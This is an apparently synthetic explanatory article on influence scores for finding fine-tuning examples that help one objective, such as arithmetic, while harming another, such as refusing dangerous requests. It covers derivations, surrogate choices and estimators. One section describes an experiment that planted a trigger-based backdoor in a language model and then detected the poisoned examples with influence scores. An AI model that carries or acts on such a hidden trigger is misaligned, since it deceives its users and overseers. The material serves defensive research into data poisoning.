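# Using influence scores to find training examples that help one objective while harming another

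## What an influence score says about a training example

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for which of a model's behaviours. Its best-known measure is the influence score, an estimate of how a trained model's result on a chosen metric would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. Developers usually want several things from a model, such as skill at a task and refusal of dangerous requests, and they can compute a separate influence score for each. An example is conflicting when its score is positive on one metric and negative on another, both by more than the noise in the scores.

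A school arithmetic problem is a likely example of training data that helps one objective while harming another. A girl planted a cherry tree when she was six, the tree takes nine years to bloom, and she is now ten. The worked answer concludes that she will be fifteen when it blooms. The problem comes from Tulu 3, an open collection of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a chosen set of data. Nothing in the text is unsafe, but in *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ranked it in the fifth of the collection that they estimate pushes a model most strongly towards unsafe answers.

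They did not score the problem for its effect on arithmetic. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, had already measured how a group of similar problems affected both arithmetic and safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. The model's accuracy on unseen problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0%. The share of 520 dangerous requests to which it gave a fully harmful answer rose from 0% to 41%, with wide variation between runs.

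Evidence from newer models is mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on GSM8K. In the experiments of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), task-style data mostly changed refusal rates by only a few points, but GSM8K raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. General instruction data did more damage. The Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tuning runs, across seven chat models. Fine-tuned models still seem able to recognize harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's internal activations still separate harmful from harmless requests, even though the model has become more likely to comply.

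### Leave-one-out retraining

A training example, written *z*, is a single item of training data; for a chat model it is typically a prompt with the answer the model should learn. The loss on an example measures how badly the model's output fits it, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to lower the average loss. The gradient of a loss is the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise that loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Developers keep some data, called the validation set, out of training and test the model on it. A validation objective is a number computed on this set that represents one thing developers want from the model.

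The most direct way to learn what an example *z* contributes is leave-one-out retraining, which means training one model on all the data and another on all the data except *z*, then comparing the two on the validation objective. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines this contribution for any numerical measure of behaviour, so the definition covers refusals as well as arithmetic.

Measuring the effect of removing examples by retraining takes many training runs. Each example needs its own retraining, and one run is rarely enough, because random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the data also change the result. In a small-network experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the outcomes of removing different examples were so noisy, and so alike, that single runs showed almost no relation between predicted and actual effects. A relation appeared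 once the researchers averaged over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports using 2,550 training runs to measure the removal of 50 examples from the training data of GPT2-small, an early language model.

### Deriving the score

Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. The derivation below follows Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Let there be $n$ training examples, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ at parameters $\theta$. The trained parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss

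$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. Training would then minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ and would settle at slightly different parameters, $\hat\theta + \Delta$. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0.$$

Because $\epsilon$ is small, $\Delta$ is small too, and a straight-line approximation around $\hat\theta$ will do:

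$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The first term vanishes, since $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum of $R$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The minus sign means that extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters to lower the loss on $z$. The inverse Hessian rescales this move. The parameters move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because doing so barely raises the loss on the other examples, and they hardly move in directions where it rises steeply.

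It remains to carry the shift over to a validation loss $V$. To first order, $V$ changes by the product of its own gradient with $\Delta$:

$$V(\hat\theta + \Delta) - V(\hat\theta) \approx -\epsilon\, \nabla V(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

$V$ need not be a loss. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the same formula for any differentiable measure of behaviour.

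### Sign, size and a worked example

In what follows, a positive score always means that the example helps. A validation loss ought to fall, so the score is the derivative above with its sign reversed:

$$I(z,V) = \nabla V(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The minus sign returns when the measured quantity should rise. The literature has no agreed sign convention. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls influence positive when an example improves the measure of quality, and *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a positive score to an example that supports a prediction. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a positive score means that the example raises the test loss, so the signs of its scores need to be reversed before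 they are compared with those from the other two papers.

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average loss, so removing it amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The predicted rise in validation loss after removal is therefore $I(z,V)/n$, the score divided by the number of training examples. Adding a new example has an effect of the same form with the opposite sign. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this to judge data not yet in the training set.

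Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, the training data are 100 numbers with an average of 4, and the loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. Training sets $\theta$ to the average, 4, and the Hessian is 1. One of the training numbers is 7, and the gradient of its loss is $4 - 7 = -3$. The first validation objective is the loss against a target of 3, whose gradient is $+1$, and the second is the loss against a target of 5, whose gradient is $-1$. The training number 7 then scores $-3$ on the first objective and $+3$ on the second. The formula predicts that removing it will lower the first loss by 0.03 and raise the second by 0.03. Retraining, which here means averaging the other 99 numbers, lowers the first by 0.0298 and raises the second by 0.0308.

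Koh and Liang made the same comparison on a real task, recognizing handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images. For a simple classifier that meets the assumptions of the derivation, the predicted effects closely matched those measured by retraining. The agreement can be much weaker in language models. In the GPT2-small experiment, scores from LoGRA, a gradient-based estimator, had an average correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects of removal. Neural networks seldom satisfy the assumptions because, as *Under the Influence* (2026) points out, their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to invert, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the estimators that researchers use instead, which need less computation.

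### History

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treated an estimator (a rule, such as taking the average, that turns data into an estimate) as a function of the data's distribution. He studied the function's first derivative, which describes how the estimate responds to a small contamination of the data. In ordinary least-squares regression, one sufficiently extreme point can tilt the fitted line arbitrarily far.

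In related work from 1972, Jaeckel described an "infinitesimal jackknife", which slightly changes a data point's weight, whereas the ordinary jackknife deletes the point. From 1977, Cook and others developed diagnostics for the effect of deleting single cases from a regression. Hampel's curve refers to the true distribution behind the data, but these diagnostics concern the dataset in hand, and Cook (1986) thought the curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostic work. The problems were small by later standards; one study from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

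Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017. Their formula for the parameter shift was already a classic result, which they credit to Cook and Weisberg. They added a way to compute the scores without writing out the Hessian, and demonstrated the method on image classifiers, spam filters and hospital records. They also changed the question from how stable an estimate is to why a model made a particular prediction.

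### What kind of explanation a score gives

An instance-level explanation accounts for a model's behaviour by pointing to particular training examples. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) contrasts this with feature attribution, which identifies the parts of an input, such as words, that mattered for an output. An influence score is a counterfactual instance-level explanation. It estimates how much better or worse the model would have done on an objective if the example had counted for less in training.

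A training example's influence depends on how the model is trained and on the objective being measured. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed can all change an example's influence, sometimes greatly. The uneven results for GSM8K across chat models are consistent with this, although they concern whole datasets. The objective matters just as much. When Koh and Liang looked for the training images that most helped a neural network recognise a certain photograph as a fish, some of the most helpful were pictures of dogs. An example's label or subject is therefore a poor guide to its score, and an example that harms an objective need not contain anything offensive or dangerous.

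A score also does not show why a training example has its effect. Koh and Liang built a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, and deliberately left only four children among some 20,000 training records. Three of the four had returned. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of them, the four training children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The score was strongly positive for the child who had not returned and strongly negative for the other three. The scores identified the influential records, but to connect the error with age, the researchers needed a second calculation, which estimated how changes to each recorded attribute would alter the loss.

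The cherry-tree problem has no such explanation yet. Reddy and colleagues noticed that their method removed arithmetic word problems more often than arithmetic written as algebra, and they suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. They call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". Kowal and colleagues see a general limitation in scoring individual examples, which offers little insight into the semantic features that drive a behaviour.

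Readers can easily misread such an explanation. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels a lion a non-carnivore, with a training image of a tiger given as the explanation. A user may take the tiger as a similar case that the model handled in a similar way, or as a claim that the loss on the lion would differ if the tiger had been left out of training. The formula estimates only the second. Even then, the estimate is distinct from the quantity it estimates, a distinction that *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) presents as a main lesson of recent work. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that a change in parameters need not change the model's behaviour.

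### Why one total hides a conflict

Ranking examples by the sum of their scores on two objectives can hide harm to one of them. The score is linear in the gradient of the objective, so the sum of an example's scores on two losses is exactly its score on the sum of those losses. An example at $+3$ on arithmetic and $-3$ on safety gets a total of zero, the same as an example that affects neither. An example at $+5$ and $-2$ gets $+3$, which conceals the harm to safety. The total also depends on how each loss is scaled. Doubling the arithmetic loss turns $+3$ and $-3$ into $+6$ and $-3$, so the example now appears helpful even though the model and data are the same.

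In the one-parameter model, the cancellation is complete. With targets of 3 and 5, the trained value of 4 is the best compromise between the two objectives, so the gradient of their sum is zero there. Each of the 100 training numbers therefore has a total score of zero, however strongly it moves the parameter towards one target and away from the other. The same is true for any model trained to the best compromise on a summed objective. A single score has the same problem if the validation set mixes arithmetic questions with dangerous requests, because averaging the loss over both combines the objectives before the score is computed. Detecting a conflict requires an influence vector, a list with a separate score for each objective, which distinguishes $(+3, -3)$ from $(0, 0)$.

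## Choosing the two validation objectives

To compute an influence vector, developers need a validation objective for each thing they want from the model. For a chat model that should solve arithmetic problems and refuse dangerous requests, they need two sets of held-out prompts and a differentiable measure of the model's behaviour on each set, because the influence formula contains the gradients of both measures. The figures that developers usually report, such as accuracy and refusal rate, are unsuitable because they count successes. A tiny change to the parameters normally leaves the counts unchanged, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere and undefined where a count jumps. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* when they looked for the training sentences that teach a language model grammar, and they replaced accuracy with a smooth quantity.

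Such a replacement is a behaviour surrogate, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the behaviour of interest. The choice of surrogate can determine whether an example appears to conflict. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and extra weight on one arithmetic problem raises the model's raw score for "Sorry" by 0.2 and for "Sure" by 0.5. The problem helps safety if the surrogate is the "Sorry" score, but harms safety if the surrogate is the "Sorry" score minus the "Sure" score, which falls by 0.3. If the problem also helps arithmetic, it is a conflicting example only under the second surrogate.

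### Surrogates and their formulas

The usual default is the loss on the desired answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$V_{\text{loss}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the validation set. Developers can use it wherever they have reference answers, but it gives every token the same weight. In a worked arithmetic solution, most tokens belong to the explanation and only a few state the result. On dangerous requests, the loss on a reference refusal can rise merely because the model now refuses in different words.

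The answer logit isolates the token that matters. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities, so the surrogate for a correct answer $a$ is $z_a(x)$. A higher logit is better, unlike a higher loss. Its weakness is that it has no term for competing answers, as in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example. A theorem in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) shows that, in the related case of small edits to a model's internal state, the edit that most raises a target token's logit can lower the token's lead over a rival.

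The margin over the best rival includes the competition:

$$B_{\text{margin}} = z_a(x) - \max_{b \neq a} z_b(x).$$

The logit margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the incorrect answers. It is positive exactly when the correct answer has the highest logit, so it closely tracks accuracy on multiple-choice questions and in classification. Only the highest incorrect logit affects the margin, and the gradient is undefined when two incorrect answers tie for it.

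Open-ended answers have no single decisive token, so researchers compare a preferred answer $y^+$ with a rejected one $y^-$:

$$m = \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

Dai and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Their loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. For safety, the preferred answer could be a refusal and the rejected one a compliant reply. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, uses almost the same loss, but first subtracts the value of $m$ under a fixed reference model and multiplies the result by a constant.

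For some behaviours, even pairs of answers are too specific. Kowal and colleagues argue that a single test answer biases the scores towards training examples with similar wording, and that no one answer captures a trait such as sycophancy. They instead use the surrogate $v^\top a(x)$, which measures the model's internal activations $a(x)$ along a direction $v$ that represents the trait. They ranked training data by its effect on how "evil" Qwen2.5-7B became after fine-tuning on flawed data, then filtered the data using that ranking. This surrogate did best on all four datasets. Using it requires evidence that the direction corresponds to what the model writes.

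Two further surrogates concern groups of people or classes of images. A fairness gap is the difference in average loss between a group $A$ that the model serves worse and a group $B$ that it serves better, $G = \bar L_A - \bar L_B$. Because the influence score is linear in the objective's gradient,

$$I(z,G) = I(z,\bar L_A) - I(z,\bar L_B).$$

An example that scores $-1$ on group $A$ and $-3$ on group $B$ scores $+2$ on the gap. It narrows the gap by harming both groups, $B$ more than $A$. Scoring the two group losses separately would show this harm.

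The loss on one class $c$ averages over the $n_c$ validation items that belong to it:

$$L_c = -\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\log p_\theta(c \mid x_i).$$

A classifier can lower $L_c$ just by predicting $c$ more often, including for items of other classes. Researchers who use class losses to find conflicts therefore compute a separate loss for every class.

### When the training loss and the objective differ

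Most of these surrogates differ from the training loss, which the influence formula allows. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2020) proved this in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*. The training loss must be twice differentiable because the formula uses its Hessian, but the objective can be any differentiable function of the parameters.

Silva and colleagues checked the result on artificial data with three clusters of points. One network learned to group the points without labels, and a second learned from the labels. For both, the researchers estimated each training point's influence on a loss that used the labels, then retrained without each point in turn. In one cluster, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation above 0.8 for every point tested, for both networks. In the other two clusters, 52% and 44% of points had a correlation above 0.8 for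 the network trained without labels, against 38% and 36% for the network trained with them. Training on one loss and measuring influence on another thus did not visibly make the estimates less accurate, though the test was small. The researchers also applied the method to word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, and traced a racial-bias score to particular passages of training text. The theorem also covers a fairness gap or a class loss.

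### Specification mismatch and approximation error

Two sets of influence scores can disagree because one is inaccurate, or because they answer different questions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separate these causes. They define influence by three choices: the behaviour $B$ that someone measures, the intervention $P$ on the training example (removing it, say, or giving it more weight), and the training process $T$ that turns the intervention into a new model. The influence of example $k$ on a validation item $q$ is then

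$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta_k$ is the model after the intervention, and the average is over any randomness in training. If two methods differ in $B$, $P$ or $T$, their scores can disagree even when both are exact. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch. Approximation error is the distance between an estimate and the exact value once all three choices are fixed.

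To observe mismatch without approximation error, they needed a model simple enough for exact calculation, so they chose a regularised linear classifier, whose training loss has a single minimum, and trained it on clothing pictures from FashionMNIST. They changed one choice at a time and ranked 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 validation pictures. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last column gives the share of training examples that had the same sign in both rankings.

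| Choice changed | Comparison by Li and colleagues | Kendall's $\tau$ | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and smooth margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over best rival | 0.747 | 82% |
| Behaviour | Loss and answer logit | 0.408 | 57% |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 75% |
| Training process | One update step and five steps | 0.957 | 99% |
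| Training process | One update step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 52% |

The comparison of loss with answer logit matters most for finding conflicts. Both are surrogates for the same goal, labeling the picture correctly, yet they gave opposite signs to 43% of the training examples. Anyone who treated them as two objectives would therefore find many apparent conflicts within a single goal. Discarding the weakest scores as noise would remove some of these, since the two rankings shared 79% of their top 5%. The same problem arises if a team measures arithmetic by loss and safety by logit, or scores one objective with a one-step method and the other with an inverse Hessian.

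With all three choices fixed, Li and colleagues could measure approximation error. As the update step grew, the first-order formula ranked examples less accurately for both the loss and the margin over the best rival. It stayed accurate for the logit, which in this classifier is a linear function of the parameters. The inverse-Hessian score also became less accurate as the extra weight on an example increased.

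In a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the choice of behaviour had a similar effect, with a $\tau$ of 0.944 between loss and margin and 0.501 between loss and logit. The choice of intervention mattered far more than in the linear model. Rankings based on removing an example were almost unrelated to rankings based on giving it extra weight. Disagreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is inaccurate unless they share a specification, and even then it shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

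### Which validation items count most

The perfect agreement between loss and smooth margin in the table holds for one validation item at a time. Li and colleagues prove that applying any strictly increasing function to a measure leaves the exact ranking for a single item unchanged. An objective averages over many items, however, and the function can change how much each item contributes. If a model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradients of the loss and of the negative log-odds are related by

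$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

They point the same way, but the loss multiplies each item's gradient by $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 for a dangerous request that the model already refuses with probability 0.99 and 0.5 for one that it refuses with probability 0.5, so the second request counts fifty times as much.

Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Dai and colleagues chose a loss with the same property because it concentrates on grammatical preferences that are still weak. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* treats it as a defect because the factor nearly eliminates the contribution of tokens the model has learned well, even when they state the fact a researcher wants to trace. In one of its tests, researchers removed the documents that TRAK, a gradient-based estimator, ranked highest for a set of facts, then retrained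 the model. Accuracy on those facts fell by 8% with the standard scores and by 40% with log-odds scores. The paper's explanation is about tokens in training documents, but the same algebra applies to validation answers. The better choice probably depends on the purpose. Log-odds suit a search for the examples that taught the model to refuse reliably, while the loss is better for finding examples that could change its response when it is unsure whether to refuse.

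### Tests on a language model

Li and colleagues also tested surrogates on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, which they fine-tuned on school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. Each training answer was an explanation followed by a letter choice. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 had a sound explanation but the wrong letter. One had an explanation that a car key is about two inches long, followed by the letter for "2 feet". Another 500 had the correct letter but an explanation copied from an unrelated question, such as a remark that water is wet for a question about which word is the odd one out. They ranked all the examples by influence and measured how well each ranking found each kind of corruption, using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and here about 0.1 for a random one.

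Detecting the two kinds of corruption required different surrogates. AUPRC for wrong letters ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 across four estimators when the surrogate was the answer logit or the answer margin. It was between 0.11 and 0.13, hardly better than chance, when the surrogate was the loss on the explanation alone. The order reversed for mismatched explanations. Gradient similarity, which compares the gradients of a training example and a validation example, reached 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The same reversal appeared in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who validated only the final letter would miss many of the examples that teach bad reasoning, and one who validated only the explanation would miss many of the examples with wrong letters.

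A second experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. The trigger was a note in the prompt about a "calibration protocol". The note appeared in 500 poisoned examples that gave wrong answers to questions marked as a review set, and in another 500 that gave right answers to questions marked as a practice set. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of triggered review questions, while its accuracy on ordinary questions was about 94%.

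TracIn, an estimator that sums gradient similarities over several training checkpoints, detected the poison with an AUPRC of 0.872 when the surrogate was the answer logit. When the surrogate was the loss on the whole response, the AUPRC was 0.481 and varied much more between training runs (a spread of 0.223, against 0.028 for the logit). Li and colleagues then removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest with the answer logit, and retrained. The backdoor's success rate fell to 5%, the same as after removing all the poison. When they instead removed the 500 examples ranked highest with the response loss, the success rate averaged 56%.

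The other estimators, gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS (a method designed for choosing fine-tuning data), all stayed below 0.23 even with the answer logit. The best surrogate also depended on the estimator in a test on photographs, where a fifth of the training labels were wrong. Switching from loss to logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered that of LiSSA, an inverse-Hessian method, from 0.535 to 0.421. In the backdoor test, the logit also beat the loss on other language models, though scores were lower on Llama-3.1-8B (0.464 for the logit against 0.115 for the loss).

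No surrogate made up for the wrong validation prompts. When the researchers removed the trigger from the prompts but still measured support for the planted answer, TracIn's AUPRC was at most 0.309. When they kept the trigger but measured support for the correct answer, AUPRC fell to 0.061 with the answer logit, which is below chance. This would be expected if the poisoned examples had moved to the bottom of the ranking, among those that most harm the correct answer. Checking both ends of the ranking could still find them.

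### How a validation set can mislead

A validation set may also differ from the intended objective unintentionally. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score a chat model's answers. They reversed 6.6% of 15,000 such choices so that the longer answer won, imitating labellers who mistake length for quality. Then they ranked the choices by estimated harm to the reward model's performance on several validation sets.

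The first validation set, Concise, contained pairs in which the better answer was also short. Influence scores computed on this set detected the reversed choices with an AUC of 0.800, meaning a reversed choice ranked as more harmful than an untouched one 80% of the time. A second set, Verbose, contained pairs in which the better answer was long, and its AUC was 0.202. The full validation set, which combined the two, detected the bias, but less well than Concise alone. Min and colleagues interpret the Verbose result as a failure to separate length from quality. However, its AUC is also almost exactly 1 minus the Concise AUC, as one would expect if the reversed choices help one objective and harm the other. Combining the two sets would then partly cancel the signal.

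Retraining supports this reading. When Min and colleagues switched the preferred answer in the 9.8% of choices ranked most harmful on Concise and retrained the reward model, its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on Concise and fell from 45% to 38% on Verbose. The two validation objectives do conflict, but over answer length. Both sets were meant to represent helpful answers, and a developer who had named them "brief tasks" and "detailed tasks" might have mistaken a labelling bias for a conflict between skills.

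The source of the validation data mattered too. When the concise pairs came from a different dataset, with other kinds of prompts and answers from a newer model, the AUC dropped from 0.800 to 0.620. The number of validation pairs mattered less, and detection of length bias levelled off at about 50 pairs. The method also worked on the original data, without artificial reversals. Human annotators disagreed with the recorded choice in 47 of the 100 highest-ranked cases, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

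A validation set is only a sample of what people want, even when it comes from the right source. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, object that ordinary influence scores treat the validation set as "an oracle of generalization". They computed the influence of 5,000 preference pairs on 3,000 validation pairs, split the training pairs into thirds by score, and continued training two small models on each third. They then tested the models on another 300 pairs from the same source. Training on the lowest-scoring third made the models worse. The highest third first lowered the test loss and then raised it, while the average margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing. Only the middle third steadily improved both measures.

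Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top-scoring pairs overfit the validation set, widening the margin on some pairs while narrowing it on many others. Their truncated influence function therefore keeps only pairs with scores between a lower and an upper threshold. Large gradients may be part of the explanation, because the scores are plain products of gradients and so depend on the size of a training example's gradient as well as its direction. Dai and colleagues divided by that size to stop a few sentences from dominating. Whatever the cause, the highest-scoring examples for an objective need a test on fresh data before anyone treats them as the most valuable. Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair could help one model and harm another, so a list of conflicting examples may not carry over to a new model.

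### A checklist for the two objectives

Before computing any scores, developers can check four things.

1. The training data, the two validation sets and the final test data should be disjoint, with near-copies removed. Dai and colleagues chose sentences with one set of grammatical pairs and measured the effect of removing them on another. Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on the second set more than removing similar random sentences did, for all 15 grammatical phenomena, by a median of about 12 percentage points.
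2. The prompts and formats should match each other and the situation of interest. If the arithmetic set uses the chat format and the safety set uses bare questions, part of any conflict may concern the format. Context matters within a prompt as well: Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, found near-zero or negative alignment for a target built in the wrong context.
3. The answers in the two sets should be of similar length, and so should the preferred and rejected answers within each pair. Worked solutions are usually much longer than refusals, and without balancing, an example that teaches brevity could appear to help safety and harm arithmetic.
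4. Both surrogates should track the behaviour that they stand for. Developers can compute each surrogate on several saved versions of the model, along with the actual accuracy or refusal rate, and see whether the two move together. Repeating the scoring with a second plausible surrogate is a further test, and an example whose sign changes between the two is a poor candidate for removal.

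## Computing both scores for every training example

Once developers have chosen two validation objectives, they need to compute every training example's influence score for each one. The formulas for the two scores differ only in the objective's gradient, so most of the computation can be shared. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run each training example through the model once, compute the gradient of its loss, compress the gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, and store it.
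2. Compute one gradient per objective, averaged over that objective's validation set, and compress it in the same way. Reverse its sign if the quantity should rise.
3. Multiply each objective gradient by an approximate inverse Hessian, which is the curvature correction.
4. Take the dot product of each stored training gradient with each corrected objective gradient. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.)
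5. Save a table with one row per training example and one column per objective. Each row is that example's influence vector.

Step 3 corrects the objective gradients because there are only two of them. The Hessian is symmetric, so the correction gives the same score whichever gradient receives it:

$$\nabla V^{\top}\left(H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\right) = \left(H^{-1}\nabla V\right)^{\top}\nabla L(z).$$

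For the Tulu 3 collection, the right-hand order needs two corrections instead of the 939,343 that the left-hand order would need. Because scores are linear in the objective's gradient, the averaging in step 2 also means that a set of 500 validation items needs one score instead of 500.

### Why a second objective costs little

Most of the computation goes into the training gradients, which do not depend on the objective. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reports how fast gradients can be computed and examples scored with LoGRA, its method for compressing gradients, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. At those speeds, computing and storing the training gradients would take about 59 hours on one A100 processor. Scoring all the text against 256 queries would then take less than two hours, and an arithmetic objective and a safety objective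 would need only two queries.

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, also reuse one set of training gradients for three objectives. They multiply it separately by the gradients of a validation loss, a fairness gap and a loss on deliberately altered inputs.

Developers who know both objectives in advance don't need to store the gradients. The *Bergson* (2026) library can stream through the training data, compute each gradient, take its products with the objective gradients and save only the scores. This needs little disk space and no compression. Adding a new objective requires another pass through the data, but developers who plan to repeat the scoring with a second surrogate can avoid this by including it from the start or storing the gradients.

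### What each estimator keeps and drops

The main estimators differ in how they treat curvature, gradient size and the history of training.

| Estimator | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | Size and direction of gradients in the final model | Curvature and earlier training |
| Gradient cosine | Direction of gradients in the final model | Gradient size, curvature and earlier training |
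| TracIn | Gradients and step sizes at several checkpoints | Curvature and whatever happens between checkpoints |
| TRAK | Approximate curvature, averaged over several models | Detail lost in projection, and weak scores |
| EK-FAC | Full gradients and curvature within each layer | Interactions between layers |
| LoGRA | Projected gradients and their curvature within each layer | Detail lost in projection |
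| LoRIF | A larger projection and its main curvature directions | All but the largest part of each projected gradient |

The plain gradient product replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which can reverse a score's sign. Suppose a model has two parameters and a diagonal Hessian with entries 10 and 1, so the training loss curves ten times as sharply in the first parameter as in the second. A training example has the gradient $(2, -1)$, the arithmetic objective has $(1, 0)$ and the safety objective has $(1, 1)$. The plain products are $+2$ for arithmetic and $+1$ for safety, so the example appears to help both. With the inverse Hessian, the scores are $+0.2$ and $-0.8$, so the example helps arithmetic but harms safety.

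Yang and colleagues nevertheless defend the plain product, arguing that a poor approximation to the inverse Hessian can do more damage than leaving it out, and that the product still separates good examples from bad ones. They tested the methods on five image datasets with labeling errors by removing the 5% of images each method ranked as most harmful and retraining. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the plain product, 82.1% with LiSSA, 81.3% with EK-FAC and 80.9% with nothing removed. The differences between methods are small, and finding mislabeled images is probably easier than predicting the effect of an ordinary example.

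TracIn starts from a single training step. If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, its parameters change by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, and a validation loss $V$ falls by about $\eta\,\nabla V^{\top}\nabla L(z)$. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these reductions over $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z,V) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla V(\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

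In a small digit classifier, the single-step approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the measured change in loss. Each additional checkpoint requires more computation because it adds another pass over the training data. Garima and colleagues found that rankings differ between checkpoints. In an image classifier, scores from an early checkpoint placed more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while scores from a later one placed more mislabelled trucks there. They advise choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, since gradients are tiny once training has converged. Yang and colleagues object that scores from early checkpoints may describe a model very different from the final one. An example that helps safety early and harms it later could also receive a total near zero. Both columns of the table should therefore use the same checkpoints.

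TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, approximates the network by a linear model whose inputs are gradients. It multiplies the gradient of each example's log-odds by a random matrix to obtain a shorter list $\phi$. For a validation item $q$ and a training example $i$ whose correct answer has probability $p_i$, the score from one model is

$$\phi_q^{\top}\left(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

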